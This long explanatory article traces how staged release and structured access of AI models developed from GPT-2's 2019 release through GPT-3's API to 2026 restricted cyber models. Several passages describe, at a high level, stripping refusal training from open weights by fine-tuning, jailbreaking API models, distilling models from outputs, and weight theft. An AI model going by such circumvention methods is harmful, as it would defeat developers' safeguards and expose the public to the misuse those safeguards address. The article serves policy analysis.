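# Staged release and structured access: how the idea developed from 2019 to 2026

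## What staged release and structured access mean

Staged release and structured access are two ways for a developer of artificial intelligence to let people use a model without publishing all of it at once, or at all. Under staged release, the developer releases the model in steps and studies the effects between them. Under structured access, the developer usually keeps the model on its own servers and lets people use it through a controlled interface, so that they can't copy or alter it. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released its text-writing model GPT-2 in stages over nine months of 2019. In November 2026 it launched a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, and gave it only to customers it had vetted. Both practices exist because a trained model is a file, which people can copy and alter once they have it.

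### Weights and what their holder can do

Current AI models consist mostly of weights, the numbers that a computer adjusts during training until the model gives useful outputs. The largest version of GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion of them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) estimate in the *International AI Safety Report*, an evidence survey guided by over 100 experts, that developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the weights costs almost nothing, and anyone who has the file and enough computing hardware can run the model without further help from the developer.

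An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. People often call such models "open source", but that term normally also implies that the training code and data are available and that the licence has few conditions. Meta's Llama models, for example, come with code for running them but not for training them, and their licence is restrictive.

Anyone who holds a model's weights can run it privately, which matters to people with confidential data, and can pass copies on. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new examples to change its behavior. Fine-tuning starts from the finished weights, so the holder doesn't pay for the original training. Bengio and colleagues mention models that people have fine-tuned for minority languages, legal drafting and writing medical notes.

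Retraining can also remove refusals. Developers commonly train a model to decline certain requests, such as help with a weapon, and many add separate programs that screen its inputs and outputs. Someone who holds the model can undo the safety training by retraining it on examples of compliance, and can leave out the screening programs. Most users have neither the skill nor a reason to do this, so the worry is about the few who have both. One defence is to leave dangerous material out of the original training data. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that this prevents malicious fine-tuning ten times more effectively than protections added after training, though the model may also lose some useful abilities.

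Nobody can reverse the publication of weights. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but anyone who has already downloaded it can keep it or post it elsewhere. A developer who discovers a flaw can offer a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it, so products that other firms built on the old version may keep the flaw. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022), the paper that set out the theory behind the term, points out that the effects of a technology are hard to forecast before people use it and depend on things that change later, such as what other tools become available. Whoever publishes weights therefore has to make an irreversible decision when there is the least evidence about its effects.

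The benefits of open-weight models are hard to separate from the developer's loss of control, because both come from users having the weights. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, repeats a list by Kapoor and colleagues of what sets these models apart: broader access, easier customization, the ability to adapt and run the model locally, and the developer's inability to withdraw it or monitor its use. For example, a hospital that refuses to send patient records to another company wants a model it can run locally, where the developer cannot monitor its use.

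### What an API lets the developer keep

An API, or application programming interface, is a set of rules by which one program sends requests to another. When a developer offers an AI model through an API, the weights stay on the developer's servers, which receive the user's request, run the model and send back only the answer.

Keeping a model on its own machines gives the developer controls that it would lose by publishing the model. It can log requests and look for patterns of abuse. It can refuse a request, cap how many a customer may send, or set different rules for different customers and purposes. It can also patch a fault once for everybody and revoke access. Even fine-tuning can go through an API. The customer supplies the examples, and the developer trains the model and keeps the altered version on its own machines.

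People can get around these controls. Users find wordings that get past a model's refusals, a practice known as jailbreaking, and Bengio and colleagues found that attackers still succeed at a high rate despite developers' progress. A customer can collect a model's answers and train a new model on them. Thieves might also take the weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed case as of December 2025, but they doubted that AI data centres could withstand the most sophisticated attackers. A successful theft would leave the developer in much the same position as if it had published the weights. A jailbreak is less serious in this respect because the developer can block it after noticing it.

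The arrangement also has disadvantages for honest users, who depend on the developer to keep providing access and must send it all their queries. Shevlane acknowledged an obvious criticism of structured access, that it concentrates power in companies with a commercial interest in selling the service.

### When, how and by whom

Staged release controls when a model becomes available, while structured access controls who can use it and how. Shevlane's definition of structured access includes limits on use and limits on modifying or reproducing the model, because a limit on use does little if the user can remove it.

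OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages but without structured access. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's own account, describes four steps in 2019. OpenAI released a version with 124 million parameters (learned numbers) in February, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. At each step, it put the weights online for anyone to download. Shevlane therefore declined to count GPT-2 as structured access, since OpenAI had chosen which files to disclose but could not control them afterwards. An API that opened to every paying customer on its first day, with rules on use, would be structured access without staging.

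Developers can stage who gets access to a model as well as the size of the model they release. Bengio and colleagues describe staged release as giving a model to progressively larger groups, which combines naturally with structured access. OpenAI did some of this in 2019, when it let four research organizations study GPT-2 under a legal agreement, through a secure interface to the larger versions, or with both. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, the November 2026 model went first to a small group of vetted customers, with access for all approved members of one security program to follow over the coming weeks. Access at each step was through the interface. In *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, Shao (2026) attributes the staged release to concern that the model could supercharge cyberattacks in the wrong hands.

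A staged release like GPT-2's is a delay that ends with the public having the full model, while structured access can go on indefinitely.

Staged release and structured access also fail for different reasons. Staging is useful only if somebody learns something between releases and can still act on it. Solaiman and colleagues wanted that time so that findings from the smaller versions could inform decisions about the larger ones, researchers could work on ways to reduce misuse, and the public could grow warier of what it reads. If the small version behaves too differently from the large one, or if misuse takes years to appear or happens where nobody is looking, staging delays legitimate use for little benefit. Solaiman and colleagues watched public forums for signs of misuse but admitted that they could not observe governments or sophisticated criminal groups in the same way.

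Structured access also requires that no equal substitute be freely available. Shevlane noted that if others can easily reproduce a system, they will be able to share it without the controls. A refusal from an API achieves little against a user who can download a model that does the same job. Much of the later argument is therefore about marginal risk (the extra harm a release makes possible beyond what existing tools already allow) and the open-weight lag, the time between a capability's first appearance in a restricted model and its appearance in an open-weight one. Bengio and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that the leading closed models were less than a year ahead on prominent benchmarks. On that estimate, restricting any one capability is useful for only a short time, and its value depends largely on the preparation window, the part of the lag that defenders can use to fix weaknesses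 or adapt. However, an open-weight model can match a restricted one on general tests and still be worse at the particular dangerous task, in which case the restriction still has some effect.

### Before 2019

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) described machine learning as a field in which researchers routinely put a large share of new work online, sharing anything from a rough outline of a system to its full source code. This let each group build on what the others had done. When researchers held something back, it was usually to protect intellectual property, for instance to keep a rival from publishing the next result first. They also held back in small ways, such as releasing code without the settings that made it work well.

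The 2018 paper grew out of a February 2017 workshop in Oxford and had 26 authors, from universities, OpenAI, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and elsewhere. It raised the question of whether researchers should sometimes delay or withhold AI findings for security reasons. Two of its authors, Miles Brundage and Jack Clark, later co-wrote OpenAI's account of the GPT-2 release, as did Amanda Askell, who had attended the workshop.

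The main precedent was computer security. A researcher who finds a flaw in widely used software normally tells those responsible for it privately, gives them time to produce a fix, and only then publishes. This practice is called coordinated disclosure or, in the 2018 paper, responsible disclosure. Security researchers also tend to publish a demonstration that a flaw exists rather than a working attack, and some leading conferences consider disclosure when they accept papers. The secrecy is temporary, and it serves a purpose because the people warned can act on the warning.

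The equivalent for an AI model is less clear, and Brundage and colleagues list it as an open question. It is uncertain whom a developer should notify, how long beforehand, and what counts as a patch. A flaw in a browser has an owner who can repair it, but a model that writes convincing false news affects millions of readers, with no such owner to notify, and it is hard to say when those readers are ready. The comparison fits much better when the model's dangerous skill is finding software flaws, because the developer can report them to the people who maintain the software. CNA reported that OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Cyber, disclosing 304 critical findings and proposed fixes to the maintainers of the Linux operating system.

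Brundage and colleagues also raised two alternatives to simple delay that now look familiar. Companies were already selling services such as image recognition through a central provider, without showing customers the technical details, and the paper asked whether this model could spread a capability widely while making misuse harder. It also asked how the model would remain viable once more people had the computing power, data and skill to build the tools themselves. The second alternative was selective sharing, such as sharing AI research on offensive hacking among trusted organizations that would use it to find vulnerabilities.

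*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) presented these ideas as topics for research and took the case for openness seriously. It argued that concern about misuse should not become an excuse for secrecy motivated by competition, and that anyone who restricts publication should state the reasons publicly. It also treated cryptography as a warning. Like AI, cryptography consists of immaterial algorithms that run on ordinary hardware and have many legitimate uses, and governments had run into difficulties when they tried to restrict it through export controls. A year after the paper appeared, OpenAI announced GPT-2 and had to decide how openly to release it.

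### Turning points, 2018–2026

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| February 2018 | Researchers ask in public whether to delay or withhold some AI findings | Brundage and colleagues |
| February 2019 | OpenAI announces GPT-2 and publishes only the smallest of four versions | Solaiman and colleagues |
| November 2019 | OpenAI publishes the full GPT-2 | Solaiman and colleagues |
| June 2020 | OpenAI announces its API, the route by which approved users reach GPT-3 | Shevlane |
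| January 2022 | Shevlane sets out structured access as a general approach | Shevlane |
| May 2024 | The AI Seoul Summit establishes company policies that tie dangerous capabilities to safeguards | Zhang |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek publishes the weights of R1, comparable to OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks | Bengio and colleagues |
| August 2025 | OpenAI publishes gpt-oss, its first open-weight models since GPT-2 | Bengio and colleagues |
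| February 2026 | An international expert survey puts the open-weight lag at under a year | Bengio and colleagues |
| By June 2026 | Anthropic keeps its Mythos model from public release over cybersecurity concerns | Zhang |
| 5 November 2026 | OpenAI gives GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of vetted customers | CNA |

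## GPT-2 and the first staged release, 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in the post *Better language models and their implications*. OpenAI had trained the model only to predict the next word of a text, using 40 gigabytes of writing from 8 million web pages. This was enough for the model to continue almost any opening passage, sometimes for a page or more, in prose close to human quality. It still made strange mistakes, such as describing fires burning under water, and a user usually needed a few tries to get a good sample. On familiar subjects such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, about half of the samples were reasonable.

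OpenAI published the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, along with a paper and the code for generating text. It held back the larger versions, the training code and the dataset. It said it did this because people might use large language models to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale", and gave misleading news articles, impersonation, automated abuse on social media, spam and phishing as examples of misuse.

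"Better Language Models and Their Implications," OpenAI's February 2019 post announcing GPT-2, acknowledged that some researchers could already reproduce the results and publish them. OpenAI hoped that withholding the full model would limit how many organizations did so at first and give the field more time to discuss the implications. The company called the decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. The post does not use the phrase "staged release" or give a timetable, but OpenAI promised to discuss the strategy again in six months.

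### The first objections

Headlines soon described an AI "too dangerous to release", which is stronger than anything OpenAI had written. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called the headline overwrought, though she also thought GPT-2's text astoundingly humanlike. The complaint about hype had some basis apart from the headlines, because a company benefits when the public hears that its product is frighteningly good, and OpenAI kept outsiders from checking by withholding the full model. In February they could try the smallest version, but they could see only samples from the largest, which OpenAI had picked by hand. OpenAI admitted this in a footnote and said it thought the samples were fairly representative.

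According to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, a newsletter article from August 2019, OpenAI's decision had "rankled many" in the field because nobody could replicate the results without the code and training details. Outsiders also could not measure the large model's biases or test its weaknesses.

*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, posted on 15 February 2019 on the website of fast.ai, a group that teaches machine learning, made a case for releasing the model. The post argued that side because it had received little thoughtful input so far, and declined to say whether OpenAI should have released the model. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, published in the online AI magazine The Gradient, defended OpenAI. It addressed the comparison with Photoshop, which had long let people make fake images, by arguing that fakes had never been so easy to produce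 and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

Much of this disagreement is about what limits disinformation. A machine that writes for almost nothing is a serious concern if the limit is the cost of writing, but much less of one if the hard part is getting accounts, audiences and trust. In February 2019 there was little evidence for either view.

### May: a policy, and four partners

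In May OpenAI released the version with 355 million parameters and named its approach "staged release." It shared the two largest versions, with 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters, only with selected partners.

In deciding to release the 355M model, OpenAI judged it riskier than the smallest one but much less risky than the largest, and believed that many groups could already train something equally capable. The factors it listed included how easily different users could get coherent text from each size, how soon others would replicate the model, how much demand there was for good uses, and what signs of misuse it had seen. The list contained no thresholds, so outsiders could not tell from it what finding would stop the next release.

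OpenAI also published a portion of the training data and text generated by each of the four versions, about 250,000 samples per version and setting. This let researchers study the output of models they weren't allowed to run.

The four partners were Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin. Oregon worked on tests for bias, and Texas studied how well detectors recognized text from fine-tuned versions of GPT-2. As Solaiman and colleagues summarized the agreement, partners could use the model only for approved research, could not share it, and had to report to OpenAI every four weeks. They also had to show OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it.

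Terms like these give the developer a good deal of influence over its own examiners. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford, proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose who got early access, partly so that auditors would not have to fear losing it for reporting unflattering results.

### August: the 774M model

OpenAI released the 774M version in August, along with the first edition of its report on the staged release, leaving only the 1.5B model private. The company said the decision was based on its research with partners and others since May, and it had found no malicious use of the versions already released.

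OpenAI said, however, that two of the new findings, from Cornell and another laboratory, made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models". At Cornell, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain showed people news articles and asked whether they found them credible. In one group, 72% judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had generated the GPT-2 samples and periodically selected some of them for the readers, to imitate how a disinformation team would work. The 72% therefore measures GPT-2 with a human editor and is weaker evidence of what the model could do unattended.

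OpenAI was more encouraged by how other developers had behaved. Hugging Face, which made tools for language models, had decided in May against releasing a large GPT-2 model. AI21 Labs, a start-up, trained a text generator and published only a 345-million-parameter version, noting that this matched the public versions of GPT-2. OpenAI had spoken with "more than five groups" that had replicated GPT-2 (*How to Share Dangerous AI* reported five), and nobody had yet published a full-size model. OpenAI concluded from this that coordination was difficult but possible.

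The same post mentioned that the chipmaker NVIDIA had trained a GPT-2 model with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as many as the version OpenAI was holding back.

### Two students and $50,000

In August 2019, after the 774M release, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, published a model as large as the full GPT-2. Neither had previous experience with language models. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues estimated in *OpenGPT-2* that training cost about $50,000 in cloud computing.

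The students had to rebuild the missing parts. OpenAI had said that its training pages came from links on Reddit, the discussion site, that had received at least three points from users, so the students collected links the same way. They removed duplicate pages, text in other languages and very short documents, without knowing whether OpenAI had used the same filters. They tried several times to ask OpenAI about such details, without success. They adapted the training code of Grover, a news-writing model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, and kept most of its settings. Their model came close to GPT-2 on most of the standard tests of how well a model predicts unseen text.

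The students gave two reasons for publishing. They argued that OpenAI's strategy depended on GPT-2 being difficult to copy, and that if two beginners could copy it, an "overwhelming number" of others could too. They also argued that strong language models were the best available tools for detecting machine-written text, so publishing one would help with detection.

The students' replication was the first full demonstration of the objection that withholding a model achieves little once others can build and share the same thing. It is a good argument, but their case shows somewhat less than they claimed. They had two faculty members as co-authors, free computing from Google and a working codebase to start from. A small spam operation had none of these, though a government or a large criminal group could have bought them. Replication soon became much cheaper. Willison (2024), in *28th May 2024*,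 described a program by Andrej Karpathy that could train the smallest GPT-2, less than a tenth the size of the Brown model, in 90 minutes for $20.

OpenAI could reply that it had expected only a delay, and that most of those who could have ended the delay chose not to. Solaiman and colleagues describe another student, Connor Leahy, who built his own version, intended to release it, and changed his mind after discussing it with others. But one group can end the delay by publishing, however many others hold back, and in this case one did so six months after the announcement.

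Interest in the withheld dataset outlasted interest in the model. OpenWebText, the students' replacement for the dataset, was still getting close to 500,000 downloads a month in 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023). The downloads suggest that many researchers had a use for the data OpenAI had kept private.

### Does releasing a generator help to detect it?

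The argument that publication helps defenders came from Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), whose paper *Defending Against Neural Fake News* introduced the Grover model in May. Its largest version had the same design and size as the full GPT-2, but was trained on 120 gigabytes of news articles. A user supplied a headline, date and outlet name, and Grover wrote a matching article.

Zellers and colleagues first tested how convincing Grover's articles were. Paid raters scored 100 articles of each kind, with three raters for each article. They gave human-written propaganda an average of 2.19 out of 3 for trustworthiness, and Grover's rewritten versions 2.42. The team then trained several detectors to tell Grover's articles from real news, each on 5,000 articles by Grover and 5,000 by people. A detector built from Grover reached 92% accuracy, and the best of the others reached 73%. The team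 concluded that Grover was the best defence against its own articles, and that this showed the importance of releasing strong generators.

The test was close to a best case for that conclusion because the detector and the generator came from the same training run. The team took the generator after 800,000 training steps and started the detector from the model at 700,000. A platform facing an unknown model, perhaps one that the attacker has fine-tuned, has no such closely related model to start from.

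OpenAI's own tests suggest that the generator's weights are less necessary for detection than Zellers and colleagues thought. Its first detector was a simple statistical program that looked at which words and pairs of words a text contained. The program's accuracy depended on how GPT-2 chose its words. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, then draws one at random using those probabilities. When GPT-2 could draw from its whole vocabulary, the program scored 88% on the smallest version's writing and 74% on the largest version's, on a test where guessing would score 50%. Many users instead limit the draw to the 40 most likely words, which gives more coherent text but makes the model repeat common words more than people do. On this text, the program scored 97% for the smallest version and 93% for the largest.

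In November OpenAI published a stronger detector, which identified the largest model's text about 95% of the time. OpenAI had built it by fine-tuning RoBERTa, a Facebook language model designed to analyse text rather than write it, on samples of GPT-2's output. A defender could therefore build a good detector from a different model and enough examples, which a developer can publish without releasing the weights. Having the weights still helps, because a defender can then produce text with every setting an attacker might choose, or from a fine-tuned copy. OpenAI found that detectors were more reliable when they had trained on a range of settings.

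None of these detectors was accurate enough for a large platform. Suppose one post in a hundred is machine-written and a detector is right 95% of the time on both human and machine text. Out of a million posts, it would catch 9,500 of the 10,000 fakes but also flag 49,500 human-written posts, so about five of every six flags would be wrong. OpenAI estimated in August that a working system would need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy, and that fine-tuning the generator lowered the detectors' scores further. It recommended combining detection with human judgement and information about where a text came from.

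### November: finishing the schedule

OpenAI released the 1.5B model in November, after other developers had published larger ones. It said it went ahead because the weights would help people detect GPT-2's output and because completing the original plan would provide "a test case of a full staged release process" for the developers of later, more powerful models.

The last results from the partners came out at the same time. Cornell had asked people to rate the credibility of text from three of the four versions on a ten-point scale. The 355M model scored 6.07, the 774M model 6.72 and the 1.5B model 6.91. OpenAI took the small gap between the last two as a reason to release the largest.

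That reasoning fits the idea of marginal risk, but OpenAI had set the baseline itself by publishing the 774M model in August. The full model scored 0.84 points higher than the 355M model, and most of that gain had come with the August release. A developer that always compares its next release with its last one can add a lot of risk in small steps without ever having to justify the total.

Middlebury's researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist writing from four ideological positions (white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism) and got models that produced synthetic propaganda for each. Detectors identified the output poorly, though they could still give an expert grounds for suspicion. The study showed that a group could make such a model, but not whether the propaganda would persuade anyone or save much work for people who already write their own. The finding came too late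 to affect most of the release, because three versions of GPT-2 were already public.

Solaiman and colleagues looked for signs of real misuse by three kinds of actor: people with little skill, people with moderate programming ability and some resources, and highly capable groups with long-term backing, often from states. They found talk of misuse among the least skilled, which they attributed mostly to press coverage of GPT-2, but saw no sign that these people had the means or the plans to act. OpenAI found some discussion of spam and phishing, but no code, documentation or actual cases. It concluded that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

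The report ended by recommending that AI organizations develop frameworks for weighing the benefits of a release against its risks, build infrastructure for distributed risk analysis so that many outside groups can examine a model before and after release, and set up channels of communication with one another. The last recommendation came from OpenAI's experience that nobody knew whom to contact at another laboratory about an unreleased model, or how to discuss one without giving away proprietary information.

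In *Why We Released Grover*, Zellers (2019) suggested that researchers uploading a potentially dangerous model could first share the code of a smaller one, and that reviewers might then vote on whether to publish the rest. He admitted that the idea had unresolved problems.

### How much the experiment could show

Because OpenAI found almost no misuse, supporters and critics of the staged release could both claim to have been right. Staging might have worked by giving platforms and readers time to prepare. GPT-2 might never have been dangerous, in which case the delay only held researchers up for nine months. Or people might have misused it where OpenAI wasn't looking. The evidence was consistent with all three explanations, and there was no comparison case, such as a similar model released all at once. The monitoring in the report also covered almost only the smaller versions, since the full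 model came out at the same time as the report's final edition.

Probably no plausible finding would have changed the schedule. By November OpenAI knew that people found the text convincing, that extremists could adapt the model and that detectors were too weak to rely on, and it released the model anyway. That may well have been the right decision, since larger models were already available. But it means the final step showed that a company could complete the procedure, but did not test whether the procedure could stop a harmful release.

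The Brown students' model gave the public something close to the full GPT-2 about six months after the announcement, so the delay achieved little in its last three months. The first six months produced the partner studies, the collection of sample text, and a template agreement for sharing unreleased models. There is much less evidence that the public became warier, as had been hoped, and none of the studies measured this. OpenAI's intervals of about three months between stages were also a matter of judgement. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), a review of release methods, found no standard interval and noted that serious research on social effects takes anything from weeks to years.

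Jack Clark, who co-wrote the February announcement, later became more sceptical of arguments of this kind. *3rd June 2024* (Willison, 2024) quotes his reflections, five years on, about how hard it is to forecast such risks and how much of a problem that becomes when people use imagined future harms to justify present policy. Clark still stood by the announcement's recommendation that governments monitor the spread and effects of AI more systematically.

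OpenAI wrote in August 2019 that staged release, together with sharing models among partners, was likely to be "a key foundation of responsible publication in AI". It published no weights of any size for GPT-3, its next language model.

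## GPT-3 and the move from weights to a paid API, 2020–2021

In May 2020 OpenAI published a paper describing GPT-3, a family of language models. The largest had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as the full GPT-2. On 11 June OpenAI launched an API for the models, its first commercial product, as Vanian (2020) reported in *Buzzy research lab OpenAI debuts first product*. Customers sent in text and received a continuation of it. They could get the model to do a task, such as pulling keywords out of a passage, by including a few worked examples in the request. The Next Web (2020) remarked in *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* that the company had once withheld its text generator for fear of misuse and now wanted to sell the technology to businesses.

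### Why OpenAI kept the weights

OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for offering an API instead of open-sourcing the models. First, revenue would pay for its research, safety and policy work. Second, the models were so large and expensive to run that only bigger companies could have used the weights, whereas an API would also reach small ones. Third, an API would let OpenAI respond to misuse. Because OpenAI could not predict what people would do with the models, it considered starting with an API and widening access over time "inherently safer" than releasing a model whose access it could not adjust later.

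The argument about hardware supports offering an API but not withholding the weights, since OpenAI could have offered an API and released the weights too. It also weakens the argument about misuse, because if only larger companies could run GPT-3, a small spam operation could have done little with the weights. OpenAI could answer that computing gets cheaper and published weights cannot be recalled, that some of the GPT-3 models were much smaller than the largest, and that governments running propaganda campaigns can afford the hardware.

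That leaves revenue and misuse as reasons for keeping the weights. They are hard to tell apart from outside because both would lead a company to keep the model on its own servers and screen its customers. OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 when it had no product to sell, and it refused uses of GPT-3 that people would have paid for, which both suggest a safety motive. But any new service has limited capacity and a reputation to protect, which could also explain the refusals. OpenAI also had large costs, and Microsoft had invested $1 billion in it about a year earlier. Weeks before the API launched, as TechTalks recounted, Microsoft had announced a supercomputer built exclusively for OpenAI. Shevlane concluded that both motives played a part. The commercial motive would probably have been enough to keep the weights private, and the effect of the safety motive is easier to see in the rules OpenAI set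 for customers.

In September 2020 OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft. OpenAI said the licence was for Microsoft's own products and services and would not affect API customers, while Microsoft announced that it would "exclusively license" the model. According to ETCentric's *Microsoft Inks Deal with OpenAI for Exclusive GPT-3 License* (2020), Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said the deal would let the company expand its cloud platform "in a way that democratizes AI technology", meaning that more people could use the technology through Microsoft. An exclusive licence loses most of its value once anyone can download the same model, so the deal gave OpenAI another commercial reason not to publish GPT-3. OpenAI did not say in its announcement whether Microsoft's products would have to pass the same review as other customers' products.

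### How the controls worked

Developers who wanted to use GPT-3 in 2020 had to fill out a form about their background and reasons for wanting access, and OpenAI admitted applicants in batches, according to Educative's *Accessing the OpenAI API*. OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications by September. Approved applicants could experiment through a web page or connect their own software to the API.

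Developers needed a second approval before offering a product to the public. In this "production review", OpenAI asked who the users would be, how risky the application was, and how the developer planned to deal with misuse. It paid particular attention to how open-ended the product was, and was reluctant to approve tools that let anyone produce large amounts of any text they liked, because these would be easy to misuse. Developers could improve their chances by having a person check the output, limiting its length, or restricting the tool to one subject.

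Shevlane describes how a developer might keep a GPT-3 chatbot to one subject. OpenAI did not want customers to build general chatbots, but its documentation suggested that one confined to mathematics would probably be acceptable. The developer could write a template containing a few mathematical questions with answers, followed by a question about politics with a polite refusal, and add each user's question at the end. GPT-3 would tend to continue the pattern and refuse other subjects, though this was not guaranteed. OpenAI could see the prompts sent to its servers, so it could in theory notice if the developer dropped the template.

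Once a product was running, OpenAI capped how much text it could process and how fast, monitored its use, and offered developers a free filter to screen for harmful content. It cut off customers whose applications caused harm, such as harassment, spam or astroturfing (faking grassroots support). It also relied on developers to supervise their own users, and cut off those who did too little to prevent misuse.

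VentureBeat reported that more than 300 applications were using GPT-3 by March 2021. OpenAI ended the waitlist on 18 November 2021, 17 months after the API launched, and credited its progress on safeguards, including models that followed instructions better, the filter, the review before launch and monitoring for misuse. AIwire's *OpenAI GPT-3 Waiting List Dropped as GPT-3 Is Fully Released* (2021) listed Cuba, Iran and Russia among the countries still excluded.

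At the same time, OpenAI (2021) published a list of prohibited content that included hate, malware, spam and attempts to influence politics. It also banned adult content, because its system could not reliably tell harmful from acceptable material. Anyone in a supported country could now start experimenting without approval, so OpenAI relied less on choosing its users and more on monitoring their use.

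### The misuse OpenAI expected and the misuse it found

The API let OpenAI look for misuse in its own records instead of on public forums. In March 2022 it published *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse*. OpenAI had expected mainly influence operations, meaning organized campaigns to mislead the public, and had designed its guidelines and detection systems around them. It reported stopping "hundreds of actors" trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam promoting dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies.

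OpenAI originally limited the length of GPT-3's output because earlier influence operations had involved people writing long misleading articles. When it let a few customers generate longer text as a trial, it found that the limit had made little difference to how often users broke the rules. It came to suspect that short posts amplifying misleading content were the greater risk. OpenAI could test and reconsider the limit because it still controlled the model, which is good evidence for the practical advantage it had claimed in 2020.

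The account is weaker evidence of how much misuse took place. OpenAI gave no breakdown of the hundreds of cases and no estimate of what it had missed, though it said it was looking into sharing statistics. A careful propagandist asking for short political comments through an approved marketing tool would look much like any other customer. The most capable groups also had reason to avoid a service that kept records. OpenAI's findings therefore show that low-level abuse was common and varied, but not that influence operations were rare.

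OpenAI admitted that it had thought of GPT-3 as an internal research project when training it, and had filtered toxic material out of the training data less aggressively than it might have. It also admitted that it had been slow to act on kinds of misuse for which it had no clear policy. But it found that safety work could help sales. Customers overwhelmingly preferred InstructGPT, a version fine-tuned to follow users' intentions as part of OpenAI's long-term safety research, to the original GPT-3.

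In June 2022 OpenAI and two other companies selling language models, Cohere and AI21 Labs, drew on this experience in joint guidelines, *Best practices for deploying language models*. The companies advised developers to publish and enforce rules against misuse, evaluate models and document their weaknesses, and share lessons about safety. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft sent statements of support. Percy Liang, director of a Stanford centre that studies such models, welcomed the guidelines but wrote that the legitimacy of the process mattered as well as the result.

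The three companies hoped their advice would be useful however a developer released its model, including as open source. Some of it was, such as the advice on documentation. But the enforcement tools they listed (rate limits, content filtering, approval of applications and monitoring) all depend on the developer keeping the weights. They were nearly the same tools OpenAI had used for GPT-3.

### The debate about publication norms

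While OpenAI was working out rules for customers, researchers were debating rules for publishing papers, code and models. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked when publishing research that people could misuse helps attackers more than defenders. They observed that both OpenAI and its critics had borrowed their arguments from computer security, where disclosure often favors defenders because fixes are quick to write and distribute.

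Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that AI was similar to software security. Criminals had recently imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone to obtain money. The criminals exploited people's habit of recognizing each other by voice, which is useful, deeply ingrained and impossible to patch. Similarly, Shevlane and Dafoe thought it was not enough to warn the public about machine-written text, because readers who become suspicious of everything may also stop believing what is true. They were cautious about detectors too. When the team that built Grover used its detector to screen the model's articles, the ones that passed were harder to detect, unless the detector was trained further on many of them.

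Shevlane and Dafoe's framework also considers who gains from a publication. Some attackers lack the skill to use what is published, and others could have worked it out for themselves. Publication matters most to those in between, in what they called a "Goldilocks zone" of capability. Weights are especially useful to people who could run a model but could not afford to train it. GPT-3 was far more expensive to train than GPT-2, so there were probably more people in this position, although the cost of running it kept many others out.

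Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They left out other benefits of open science, including economic growth and public scrutiny of laboratories, and said these might still justify publishing.

More contentiously, Shevlane and Dafoe argued that researchers should ignore whether somebody else will publish the same thing, and should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This conflicts with reasoning from marginal risk, which OpenAI had used to justify releasing the full GPT-2. If every laboratory reasons from marginal risk, the whole field publishes. But a laboratory that is the only one to follow their rule gives up the benefits of publishing and may not prevent anything, as the Brown students had shown.

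The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, published *Managing the Risks of AI Research* in May 2021 after two years of meetings. It advised researchers to discuss the possible consequences of their work in every paper and to report how much computing they had used, which indicates what it would cost someone else to train a similar model. It also advised laboratories to consider consequences early in a project, and conferences to judge risk separately from scientific quality. If a good paper seemed dangerous, reviewers could suggest removing details, releasing the work in stages or giving the code only to vetted people.

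The Partnership on AI worried that authors who expected reviewers to reject risky papers might hide the risks, so it warned reviewers against relying on the authors' own account. It also acknowledged that it was hard to tell whether a company was withholding research out of caution or to protect its property. Its recommendations offered little guidance on GPT-3 because they concerned publication, and GPT-3 was a product. The Partnership noted that the line between the two was often unclear in AI, but it left rules for products to future work.

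### The critics and EleutherAI

Scientists who objected to the API mostly worried about reproducibility. OpenAI had not released GPT-3's training data, and outsiders could not inspect the weights. A researcher who measured the model's biases in July 2020 also had no copy of that model to retest a year later. OpenAI told customers at the launch that it was "constantly upgrading our technology" on their behalf. Upgrades are useful to someone building a product, but a scientist who repeats an experiment and gets a different answer cannot tell whether the model has changed unless the company announces every change.

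Researchers and businesses also depended on one company's decisions. OpenAI's small program for academics received tens of thousands of applications and gave priority to work on fairness and representation, so the company influenced which questions outsiders could study. OpenAI could also change which uses it permitted for businesses. For example, a publisher of harmless erotic fiction could not use GPT-3 after November 2021 because OpenAI's filters were not yet good enough.

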